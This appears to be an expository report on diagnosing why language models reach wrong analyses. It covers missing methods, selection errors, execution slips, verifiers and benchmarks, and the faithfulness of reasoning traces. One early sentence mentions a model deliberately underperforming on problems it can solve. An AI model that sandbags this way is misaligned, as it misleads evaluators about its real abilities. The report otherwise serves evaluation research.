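# Telling a Sound Method from Its Faulty Application in AI Reasoning

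## What it means to have a method and misapply it

A language model that returns a wrong analysis may lack a valid method for that kind of analysis, or it may have one and misapply it. The final answer can look the same in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who wants to salvage the rest of the analysis or ask the same model a similar question later. Teachers have long faced this problem with pupils, and linguists with speakers, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from education and linguistics.

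### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that the most common kind learns by predicting the next word from the words so far. The term has since widened, and a recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), uses it for large models that process language, computer code, images or commands to other software. The textbook also separates the model from its harness, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and calls outside tools. Whether the harness provided a calculator therefore matters when someone reports that "the model" failed a calculation.

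A program produces an answer by repeatedly picking a next token using the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Picking the token at random is called sampling, and it means the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The trace may or may not reflect the computation behind the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Testers usually report the share of final answers that a model gets right, but readers can't tell from that share why the model got the others wrong.

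### Four ways to go wrong

A method is a procedure that gives correct results on a stated class of problems when someone carries it out correctly. Application is the use of a method on a particular problem, from choosing it to reporting the result. Suppose a car drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns along the same road at 40 km/h. The sound method for finding its average speed is to divide total distance by total time, which gives 240 km over 5 hours, or 48 km/h.

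A model with a missing method has no valid procedure for this class of problem, and might simply repeat one of the two speeds. A selection error is the use of a valid method on a problem that doesn't meet its conditions, such as averaging the two speeds to get 50, which works only when the car spends equal time at each speed. An execution slip is a mistake in carrying out a suitable method, as when the model sets up the right division but adds 2 hours and 3 hours to make 6, and gets 40. In a reporting error, the steps correctly reach 48 but the last line gives a different number. If that number is 50, the final answer is the same as in the selection error, and a reader can tell the two errors apart only by checking the steps.

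A model may also underperform deliberately, giving wrong answers to problems it can solve.

### Bugs and slips in subtraction

School subtraction illustrates what a pattern of answers can and cannot reveal. Here are three problems and the answers of two imaginary pupils.

| Problem | Correct answer | Pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger | Pupil who slips once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
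| 83 − 29 | 54 | 66 | 55 |
| 64 − 21 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

In 52 − 17, the first pupil takes 2 from 7 in the units column, gets 4 in the tens column, and answers 45. The same habit produces 66 on 83 − 29. It gives the right answer on 64 − 21, where the upper digit is larger in both columns and no borrowing is needed. The other pupil borrows correctly in 52 − 17 but is off by one in 83 − 29, which looks like a lapse.

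The classic study of such errors is Brown and Burton's *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978). They built a computer system that models a student's misconceptions, or bugs, to explain the student's mistakes and not merely identify them. An earlier report from the same project, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes a pupil who computed 328 + 917 as 1345, which is 100 too many. The pupil carried a 1 from the units column, correctly added it to the tens, and then added it again to the hundreds. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child who counts carries on the fingers and forgets to fold them back down would make this mistake.

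Another pupil's arithmetic looked random to his teacher for much of a school year, and at first to the researchers as well. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. One word problem asked for the total length of a family's trip, with 2975 miles traveled and 1828 still to go. He correctly chose to add, but answered 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that the boy had trouble with word problems too, when the error came from his procedure for adding. Brown and colleagues came to think that students are remarkably good at following procedures, but often follow the wrong ones.

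*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) sets a strict standard for attributing a bug to a pupil. The bug must predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers, and it must generate the answers to an entire test. A few chance errors are therefore very unlikely to be mistaken for a bug. The paper uses "slip" for unsystematic errors, in which people do something they did not intend to do. A bug is one kind of stable error, a mistake that recurs across repeated attempts or equivalent problems.

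A total score can't distinguish a pupil with a faulty method from one who misapplies a sound method. There are 4,095 subtraction problems in which both numbers have two digits and the result is not negative, and 2,475 of them need no borrowing. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger gets those right and the other 1,620 wrong, scoring about 60 percent. A pupil who knows how to borrow but slips on two problems in five gets about the same score.

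However, Orey and Burton (1992) noted in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had been unable to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. When no known bug fits a pupil's errors, the pupil may be making slips or may have a bug that nobody has catalogued.

The definitions themselves raise a second difficulty. Taking the smaller digit from the larger is a valid method for the 2,475 problems without borrowing. A pupil who writes 45 has therefore made a selection error, using a sound method outside its proper range, if they also have a procedure for borrowing and failed to use it. If they have no such procedure, they are missing a method. The three answers in the table are not enough to tell which is the case.

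The same distinction is hard to draw when researchers sort errors by cause. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) use five classes of student error, adapted from a scheme for programming courses. "Sloppy work" is the execution slip, and "wrong choice" is close to the selection error. "Knowledge gap" and "misconception" would usually count as a missing method. "Structural blindness", a failure to see how the parts of a problem interact, could lead to either a missing method or a selection error. The scheme has no class for reporting errors.

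Yang and Li wanted language models to write wrong solutions of a requested class. When they gave each class its own specialised generator, the solutions often fell into a neighbouring class instead, especially between misconception and wrong choice. In a pilot with GPT-5, they judged that 18 of 100 drafts missed the requested class, including half of the 20 meant to show structural blindness. Because the errors were produced on request and Yang and Li labelled them themselves, these figures are poor evidence of how often each kind occurs naturally. They do suggest that lacking a method and choosing the wrong one are hard to keep separate, even when the model is told which error to produce.

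### Competence and performance

Linguists describe the contrast between the two pupils more generally. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. Memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue can make performance fall short of competence. *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) gives a standard example: "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died." Most readers stumble over this sentence even though they know the rule for putting one clause inside another. Given time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died.

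In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. According to Hu and Levy's summary in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), he argued that such comparisons are fair only if the tester carefully controls the conditions under which both sides perform. A person who gets instructions, practice and feedback has an advantage over a machine that gets a bare question, and that advantage may fully explain the gap in their scores.

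*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence in terms that avoid the argument over whether machines know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Success and competence can each occur without the other. A student who cheats succeeds without competence, while one who knows the material may panic and fail.

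Psychologists who study people watch for both success without competence and failure despite competence. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for the first, and they suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid crediting machines with human abilities too quickly. As a result, researchers scrutinize successes but take failures at face value. This is backwards for diagnosing a wrong analysis, where the question is what the failure means.

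They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a language model fail at something it has the capacity to do.

A model can fail a test because the test makes an extra demand. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback, and the models had received neither. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

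Another obstacle is too little computation, as when a student has to do a sum in their head that would be easy with pen and paper. Models that write a reasoning trace do better on hard mathematics and science problems when the tester lets them write a longer one. Geiping and colleagues (2025) found that more computation also helped an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

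The last is interference inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network learned a general procedure, but for a while the answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new problems.

### An objection from linguistics

Katzir argues that a language model's errors show flaws in its competence, because models' "behavior directly reflects their competence." People, by contrast, can know the rule for a nested sentence and still misread it because they run short of working memory, and they often recover when they get more time. He gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang" and asked which actions belonged to the first two animals. The model replied that the sentence was too ambiguous to tell, and repeated this when Katzir asked it to think a bit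 longer. He concludes that extra time did not help because the fault was in the model's knowledge rather than in anything that kept the model from using it.

As Hu and Levy read the argument, a network, its weights and the text so far determine the probabilities for the next token, and the network computes those probabilities every time it runs. It has no tired or distracted state in which it computes something else.

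They reply that there can still be a gap between competence and performance. They propose that competence lies in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance in what the model does when someone asks it a question. For example, one test gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. Another test quotes the same words inside a question and asks which word is most likely to follow. The second test also requires the model to report its own expectations, so the model might get the grammar right and the report wrong.

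Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions about language. They tested six models on tasks that ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the two measurements agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. They conclude only that failing a question about language is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical pattern being tested. The models were small or are now old, and none saw worked examples in the prompt, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The conclusion still holds, because one model that passes the direct test and fails the indirect one is enough to support it.

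Katzir's claim that more time does not help a model has not held up well. When he asked GPT-3.5 to think longer, it answered again without first producing any working. Later models do produce working, and they improve with more of it. Katzir could reply that a model with a long trace in its context is reading a different text, so its behaviour still reflects its competence with that text. The disagreement would then be largely about what counts as the system.

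His argument also overlooks sampling, which can produce accidental errors even when the probabilities are fixed. If a model gives the right token a 95 percent probability at each of twenty independent critical steps, it gets all twenty right in only about 36 percent of runs. It would be odd to say that the model has the method only on those runs.

Hu and Levy's proposal suits grammar better than analysis. A grammatical rule usually comes down to a choice between two short strings, but calculating the load on a beam takes many steps that can be worded in countless ways, so no single string's probability would show that a model has the method. Millière grants that testers may underestimate models by measuring them badly, but he does not think this is quite what generative linguists mean by the distinction. He sees a closer parallel in a network where several internal mechanisms compete to control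 the output, and finding that competition requires evidence from inside the network.

### Which rule do the answers fit?

So far we have assumed that the pupils were trying to subtract. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what could make such an assumption true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lays out the argument.

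Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus and addition equally well. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they were adding and not "quadding", without questioning their memory or arithmetic. If there is no such fact, neither 125 nor 5 is a mistake, since a mistake is a departure from the rule one is following.

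The same goes for the subtraction table. The answers 45, 66 and 43 are all correct if the rule is to write down the difference between the digits in each column. If the rule is to subtract and then add one whenever the upper number is 83, then 35, 55 and 43 are correct too. The second rule is implausible, but three answers don't refute it. Even three hundred answers wouldn't exclude every rule of this sort, because one can always be found to fit a finite record.

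An obvious reply is to look beyond the record to the person's dispositions, meaning how they would answer if asked. On this view, someone who would give the sum of any two numbers is adding. The reply has some appeal for language models, since a tester can put thousands of new questions to them. Kripke raises three objections to it.

A person's dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so one can define a new version of quus that matches addition for numbers short enough to read and differs from it for longer ones.

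People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would naturally say that this person means addition and keeps getting it wrong. But if dispositions determine the rule, the person is correctly following some other rule and has made no mistake. This objection matters most for diagnosis, because a stable error is a disposition to answer wrongly.

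Last, a disposition is a fact about what someone will say, whereas a rule settles what they ought to say.

A defender of the reply might say that the person would always give the sum under ideal conditions. Kripke objects that if those conditions include a vastly larger brain, no one can tell what the person would do, and they might go insane. If the conditions instead give the person the means to carry out their intentions with large numbers, the reply assumes that they intend to add, which is what it had to establish.

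Philosophers still disagree about what it takes to mean addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses Jared Warren's proposal that a person means addition if they are stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, those in which they are sober, rested and clear-headed. The entry objects that a clear-headed person might still mean some variant of quus and be answering wrongly by that standard, and that this is hard to rule out without stipulating that the person means addition. David Lewis argued that addition is the better candidate for what the person means because adding is more natural than quadding, which involves an arbitrary switch. Paul Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

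A tester needs less than Kripke's sceptic demands. The question asked for 52 − 17, so 45 is wrong whatever rule the pupil had in mind. But the task doesn't settle the diagnosis, because calling that answer an execution slip presupposes that the pupil follows the standard procedure and departed from it once. A reasonable working assumption, something like Lewis's preference for the less arbitrary candidate, is that the pupil uses the simplest procedure that predicts the whole pattern of answers. The tester can then try that procedure on new problems. Brown and VanLehn worked in much this way. This falls short of proof, and the tester should be ready to find that the pupil's rule changes at some point, as the rule in Kripke's example does at 57.

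### A working criterion

These arguments suggest a definition that a tester can use without first deciding what a model knows or means. A model has a method for a class of problems, relative to a stated amount of help, if it succeeds across that class once the tester removes specified obstacles.

The class of problems needs clear limits. "Two-digit subtraction with a non-negative result" covers 4,095 problems, which a tester could give a model in an afternoon. "Subtraction" alone also covers numbers that no one will ever reach, which raises Kripke's worry. Engineering problems rarely form such a tidy set, but one can still state the range of loads, materials and geometries that a method has to cover. Success needs a threshold, fixed in advance, that allows for the slip rate (the chance of failing an item despite having the skills) and the guess rate (the chance of passing it without them).

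The obstacles need the most care, because they bring "ideal conditions" back in. A tester who removes whatever stands between the model and the right answer will find that every model has every method. So the tester has to specify the obstacles without reference to the result, such as a limit on the length of the trace or the lack of a calculator. Removing them also must not turn the system into a different one. Boghossian's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that an ordinary person with a brain the size of the universe would beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but no one takes that as a sign that the person has the potential to become world champion.

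Help given during a test can also supply the ability being tested. Lampinen's few examples may have only clarified the task for the models, as the instructions had for the human subjects. But a model can also learn from examples in its prompt, as Hu and Levy point out. His result shows that the models can handle nested sentences given a few examples, but not whether they could do so before seeing them.

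The same question arises in a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that the models match or beat the average person at puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, saw the scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. Under the working criterion, the two sides need not contradict each other. The models had no method for the shuffled puzzles without tools. If they solve the puzzles once software does the counting, they have a method given that software, and their earlier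 failure was in the counting. For an engineer whose model will run without the software, the relevant finding is that it has no method.

The verdict on the pupil who wrote 45 likewise depends on how much help the pupil gets. Without help, the pupil has a method for the 2,475 problems that need no borrowing, but not for the full 4,095. Pen and paper would not change this, because memory was not the obstacle. If the pupil gets everything right after the teacher says only "remember that you can borrow", then the pupil already had a procedure for borrowing but was not using it, and 45 was a selection error. If the pupil succeeds only with every step of borrowing written out on a card, that shows only an ability to follow the card.

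## Finding and classifying the faulty step

A model's reasoning trace may show a mistake that the reader would have to guess at from the final answer alone. The reader splits the trace into steps, finds the earliest invalid one and identifies what is wrong with it. The step may state a false rule, apply a true rule to a problem that doesn't meet its conditions, or get a calculation wrong.

### From trace to diagnosis

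Splitting a solution into steps takes care, because if a step holds two inferences, a reader can find the faulty step and still not know which inference failed. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark the first error in each, if there was one. Some solutions had a blank line after every fragment, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. The team had a language model redraw the breaks and discarded any solution whose final answer changed as a result.

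The earliest error matters most because later steps inherit it. If a model computes x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless and still give a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask only for the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows the stricter custom of mathematics competitions and counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. Its count of 780 wrong steps out of 1,860 therefore overstates the number of separate mistakes.

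One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. It then writes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which turns 208 into −28, and replaces −28 with 28. The subtraction is right, and so is the last step, since cos(−θ) = cos θ. The error is in the second step, because the correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The correct answer is 152.

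That is a wrong rule, which suggests a missing method. The car trip from the previous section, where the right answer was 48 km/h, shows the other two faults. Averaging the two speeds is a selection error, and adding 2 hours and 3 hours to get 6 is an execution slip.

A reader who suspects that a rule is false can test it on an easy case. At θ = 0°, for example, the false identity implies that cos 0° = cos 180°, or 1 = −1. If the reader suspects that the rule doesn't apply to the problem, they can list what it requires and check that the problem meets each requirement. If they suspect a calculation error, they can redo the calculation.

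On hard problems, even experts disagree about where the error is. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training and could see a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues assigned three annotators to each solution, added up to two more if they disagreed, and discarded about 30 percent of solutions because no three agreed. Among the flawed olympiad-level solutions kept in the hardest subset, the first three annotators had agreed only 48 percent of the time. The team did not ask annotators to label the type of error because it considered that intractable.

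### Grading answers and grading steps

Most of the work on step labels was meant for training models, not diagnosing them. Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answer was right, while process supervision trains it on grades for its individual steps. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on mathematical word problems in 2022. A year later, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of human labels on the steps of model-written solutions. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit the PRM800K work with establishing the modern process reward model, which learns from such labels to score the correctness of each step.

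A weakness of outcome supervision is that a right answer can rest on a flawed step. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5 percent of solutions to grade-school problems that had correct final answers. The share rose to 18.8 percent on MATH, a set of secondary-school and early university problems, and to 32.2 and 51.8 percent on two olympiad-level sets.

The solutions came from open models of 2024, but the pattern persists. For *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues had a panel of language models examine 1,920 traces that Nemotron 3 Super wrote for a 2026 mathematics competition. The final answer was right in 1,536 traces, but the panel judged that 505 of those, about a third, had at least one real defect. People did not check the panel's judgments, so the figure is rough. Anyone who checks only final answers will credit a model with a sound method in many cases where the written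 argument doesn't hold.

### What automatic step labels measure

Human step labels are expensive. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of work for 200 solutions. Math-Shepherd, a method that Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the human grader with sampling. A model receives the problem and the steps so far, and completes the solution many times. The label for the latest step is the share of completions that reach the known right answer:

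label = (continuations that reach the right answer) ÷ (all continuations)

This estimates how likely one particular model is to reach the right answer from that point, not whether the step is valid. Suppose a model continues each of three partial solutions to the car problem ten times. The counts are invented.

| Latest step | Valid? | Continuations reaching 48 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outward leg takes 120 ÷ 60 = 2 hours | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
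| The return leg takes 120 ÷ 40 = 4 hours | No | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| For a one-way distance d, the average speed is 2d ÷ (d/60 + d/40) | Yes | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |

The return leg actually takes 3 hours, but seven continuations redo the division and correct the error. The formula with d is correct, but this model often gets the fractions wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, the wrong step therefore passes and the valid one fails. If the model were better at fractions, the valid step would get a higher label even if its wording stayed the same.

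So the label measures whether the solution is recoverable. That is useful if the model will be allowed to continue, but it is a poor guide to what went wrong. Zheng and colleagues similarly object that the labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations, and that models often reach right answers through wrong steps, which inflates the labels on hard problems.

Pandit and colleagues go further and claim that process reward models in general measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. That seems too sweeping, because a model trained on PRM800K learns from people's judgements of the steps themselves. The scores below suggest that such models are better at finding errors.

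### How well verifiers find errors

A verifier is any model that judges the steps of a solution. It can be a process reward model or a general language model with instructions to check the work. ProcessBench scores it on two quantities. Let *a* be the share of sound solutions that it passes, and *b* the share of flawed solutions in which it names the correct first error. The score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is their harmonic mean:

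F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

Hard2Verify uses the same formula under the name Balanced F1. Its main task is to judge every step, so *a* and *b* there are shares of individual steps. The formula gives a low score to verifiers that approve everything. When Llama-3.3-70B was tested on finding the first error in Hard2Verify, the plain average of *a* and *b* was 49, which looks like chance performance, but its F1 was 2.5. Together, these scores imply that it passed about 98 percent of the sound solutions and located the error in about 1 percent of the flawed ones.

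| Verifier | ProcessBench, first error | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | – | – |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 73.7 |

The scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are from Wang, Singh and colleagues, who used a more elaborate prompt than the benchmark's own. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5. More capable models have come out since, so a reader today can get scores at least this high. Small verifiers have improved too. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters scored 79.5 on ProcessBench before any special training.

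The source of the training labels matters. In the original ProcessBench tests, the process reward model from Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5. The two started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a model trained on pseudo-labels instead of human labels.

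When verifiers fail on hard material, they are usually too lenient. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers marked nearly every step correct. One verifier accepted a solution that proved a claim for a single input and then asserted it in general. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic example, in which a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The verifier repeated the wrong sum in its commentary instead of recalculating, and approved it. The paper also describes a verifier that was too strict and rejected a correct area of 4 × 5 over which side of the rectangle counted as the length.

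Verifiers can also disagree because the benchmarks define errors differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while Hard2Verify gives no credit for a step that lacks enough support. A flag for missing justification doesn't belong to any of the three kinds of fault, and the reader has to supply the justification before deciding whether anything was wrong.

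GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejection, though several weaker models scored lower this way. Running several verifiers helps if the reader counts a step as wrong when any of them flags it. Majority voting does badly because verifiers that each find real errors often find different ones. In tests by Wang, Singh and colleagues, it caught only 38 to 63 percent of the wrong steps, while accepting every flag captured most of the benefit of using a panel.

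A reference solution helps models find a faulty step less than one might expect. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first mistake in wrong solutions to school problems. GPT-4o succeeded 54 percent of the time without the reference solution and 64 percent with it. On harder problems from PRM800K, the reference solution raised its success rate from 39 to 44 percent, and the rate reached 49 percent when GPT-4o first rewrote the faulty solution with as few changes as possible. A reference solution often takes a different route, so its steps don't match the ones being checked. These models are old now, but it is still sensible to ask for a minimal correction, because the first place where it differs from the original is a good candidate for the error.

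### What kinds of fault turn up

Once the faulty step is found, the fault still has to be classified. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), of the Japanese telecoms company NTT, give the most detailed count of faults by type in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They took 583 problems from the MATH test set that Llama-3.3-70B had answered wrongly, read the solutions and sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes. One problem could carry several labels. The table lists seven of the classes, each with the closest term used in this report.

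| NTT class | Count | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem used without its conditions, or its conclusion mishandled | 77 | Selection error, sometimes execution slip |
| Wrong numerical calculation | 61 | Execution slip |
| Condition in the problem ignored | 53 | Selection error or execution slip |
| Mistake in algebraic manipulation | 39 | Execution slip |
| Right conclusion, wrong value in the final answer | 37 | Reporting error |
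| Misremembered theorem or formula | 19 | Missing method |
| Unsuitable strategy | 18 | Selection error |

Another 69 labels were for misread figures, tables and charts. Llama-3.3-70B takes only text, so many of these errors may be due to a limitation of the test rather than faulty mathematics.

One of the 53 ignored conditions is that an egg collection contains at least 200 eggs. Packing the eggs in twelves or in thirteens leaves one over. The model used a sound method and correctly found that the number must be one more than a multiple of 156, but it skipped the step of applying the minimum and answered 157. When the prompt told it to check that it had extracted every condition, it answered 313.

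Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model rarely lacked mathematical knowledge and more often failed to check whether a theorem's conditions held. The counts are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. A model that never learned a theorem's conditions will also apply it where they don't hold, so some of the 77 could belong with the missing methods. MATH also covers standard school and early university topics, where a model is unlikely to lack the basic formulas.

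The data have other limits. They describe one model from 2024, so the proportions shouldn't be applied to a current model. The solutions also came from a single greedy run, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. A wrong digit in such a run could be a token to which the model gave 99 percent probability, or one that narrowly beat the correct digit. The first error would be stable and the second closer to chance, but the written solution doesn't show which occurred. The study also dropped solutions longer than 1,024 tokens, which probably removed some of the longest failures.

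Program-execution tasks give clearer evidence of where the reasoning went wrong, because running the code shows the true value of every variable at every line. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on predicting the output of 427 short programs, each on 12 inputs. The models were right 85 to 98 percent of the time. The study traced each failure to the first statement where the model's reasoning differed from the real execution, and sorted the failures into nine categories. Several match the faults described above, such as a wrong belief about what a built-in function does, a skipped statement and a misreported final output. A tool-based approach corrected 58 percent of the computation failures, as one would expect if many of them were mistakes in applying a sound method.

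### When the first visible error is not the cause

All of this assumes that the error began at the earliest step that looks wrong. Suppose a model starts the car problem by writing that the car spends equal time on each leg. It then averages 60 and 40 to get 50, which is correct given that statement. The contradiction appears only when the model calculates that the legs take 2 hours and 3 hours. A checker that reads the steps in order and accepts each one if it fits those before it may accept the false opening line and reject the true line about hours. A checker that blames the averaging will report a selection error. The actual fault is the false statement about the journey, since averaging suited the problem as the model had stated it.

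Wang, Yang and colleagues distinguish the step where an error enters from the step where it becomes visible. Their main example is a medical trace about a ten-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes who needs daily insulin. The error enters at step 2, where the trace commits to a causal claim without support. Steps 3 and 4 give plausible facts about the immune system. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", but beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic. A verifier that checked the steps in order identified step 5 as the faulty step.

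Their alternative checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can properly rest on it. If the results conflict, the method splits that part of the trace into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists a few steps where the error may have started, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency goes away. A person can do the same by hand. If correcting step 2 removes the later problem, the error more likely started at step 2 than at step 5.

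The method helps most when an error can carry through many later steps. On an arithmetic task where each row of numbers is built from the one before, it did slightly worse than a forward-only verifier on the shortest problems (98 percent against 99) and clearly better on the longest (57 against 47). On medical traces, with one of the underlying models, it found the origin of the error in 40 percent of flawed cases, against 28 percent, but it also passed fewer of the sound traces (71 percent against 82). The researchers had planted the medical errors, so each had a known origin. Naturally occurring errors may have no single source.

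Srivatsa and colleagues found that models tended to place misreadings of the question much later than they occurred, but showed no such tendency with calculation errors. A reader who suspects a wrong rule halfway through a trace should therefore check the opening lines against the problem before deciding what went wrong.

### Model judges lean towards conceptual explanations

A language model could also do the classification, and the best evidence on how well this works comes from human pupils' mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) took 100 moments from online mathematics tutoring where a pupil had gone wrong, and had two researchers agree on the reason for each. The categories included "conceptual gap", where the pupil's reasoning reveals a wrong mathematical idea, and "procedural slip", where the strategy is right but the execution is wrong. GPT-5.6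 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then classified the same moments.

The models mostly mistook procedural slips for conceptual gaps. Only 6 of the 100 moments were procedural slips, and of the 18 labels the three models gave them, 11 were "conceptual gap" and 4 were correct. Six moments are far too few to establish a rate, but "conceptual gap" was also the models' most common wrong answer for every other category. The researchers had judged that 21 of the moments could not be diagnosed from the transcript, and 35 percent of the models' labels for these were "conceptual gap". In one, the recording cut out before the pupil finished, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

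The models agreed with one another more than with the researchers, so their agreement is not good evidence that their labels were correct. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.76 to 0.78 between models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the researchers' final labels. The two researchers reached only 0.59 with each other before discussing their differences, so people also find the categories hard to apply. Under the codebook, raters check for a conceptual gap before a slip and choose the first match, which could also push doubtful cases toward conceptual gap, though the researchers followed the same rule.

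The tendency to mistake slips for missing methods has not been tested here on traces written by models, which are at least more complete than a garbled recording of a child. But if a judge made this mistake, a second or third judge would probably agree with it. It is safer to have the judge quote the faulty line and redo the calculation, and to let it answer "cannot tell".

### From one attempt to the model

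A careful step label identifies the line where the written argument in a single attempt fails, and anything that doesn't depend on that line can stand. If the fault is a wrong sum, someone can correct it and follow the remaining steps to see whether they produce a usable analysis. Neither the label nor the correction requires a view on what the model knows, and neither shows whether the model used the written steps to get its answer.

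We can infer much less about the model from the label. Suppose that 5 models in 100 lack the correct cosine identity and always write the false one, while the other 95 have it but write the false one in a tenth of their attempts. If each model makes one attempt, we should expect 5 false identities from the models that lack the correct one and 9.5 from the others. A reader who sees the false identity once should therefore think a slip is about twice as likely as a missing identity. A low enough slip rate, or enough models that lack the identity, would reverse these odds, and a reader can't learn either number from a single trace.

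Srivatsa and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they gave Qwen2.5-72B-Math a pupil's faulty solution and the reference answer and asked for a corrected version. The model left the pupil's wrong step in place and added false steps to reach the reference answer. When asked to solve the problem on its own, it got that step right.

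## Checking whether the written steps produced the answer

A faulty line explains a wrong answer only if the model used the written steps to reach it. Likewise, sound steps explain a correct answer only if the model used them. In the car problem, a model could write 240 km ÷ 5 hours = 48 km/h but have recalled the 48 from seeing the puzzle many times in training. It might then fail if the distances were different. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

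### Plausible steps with an unstated cause

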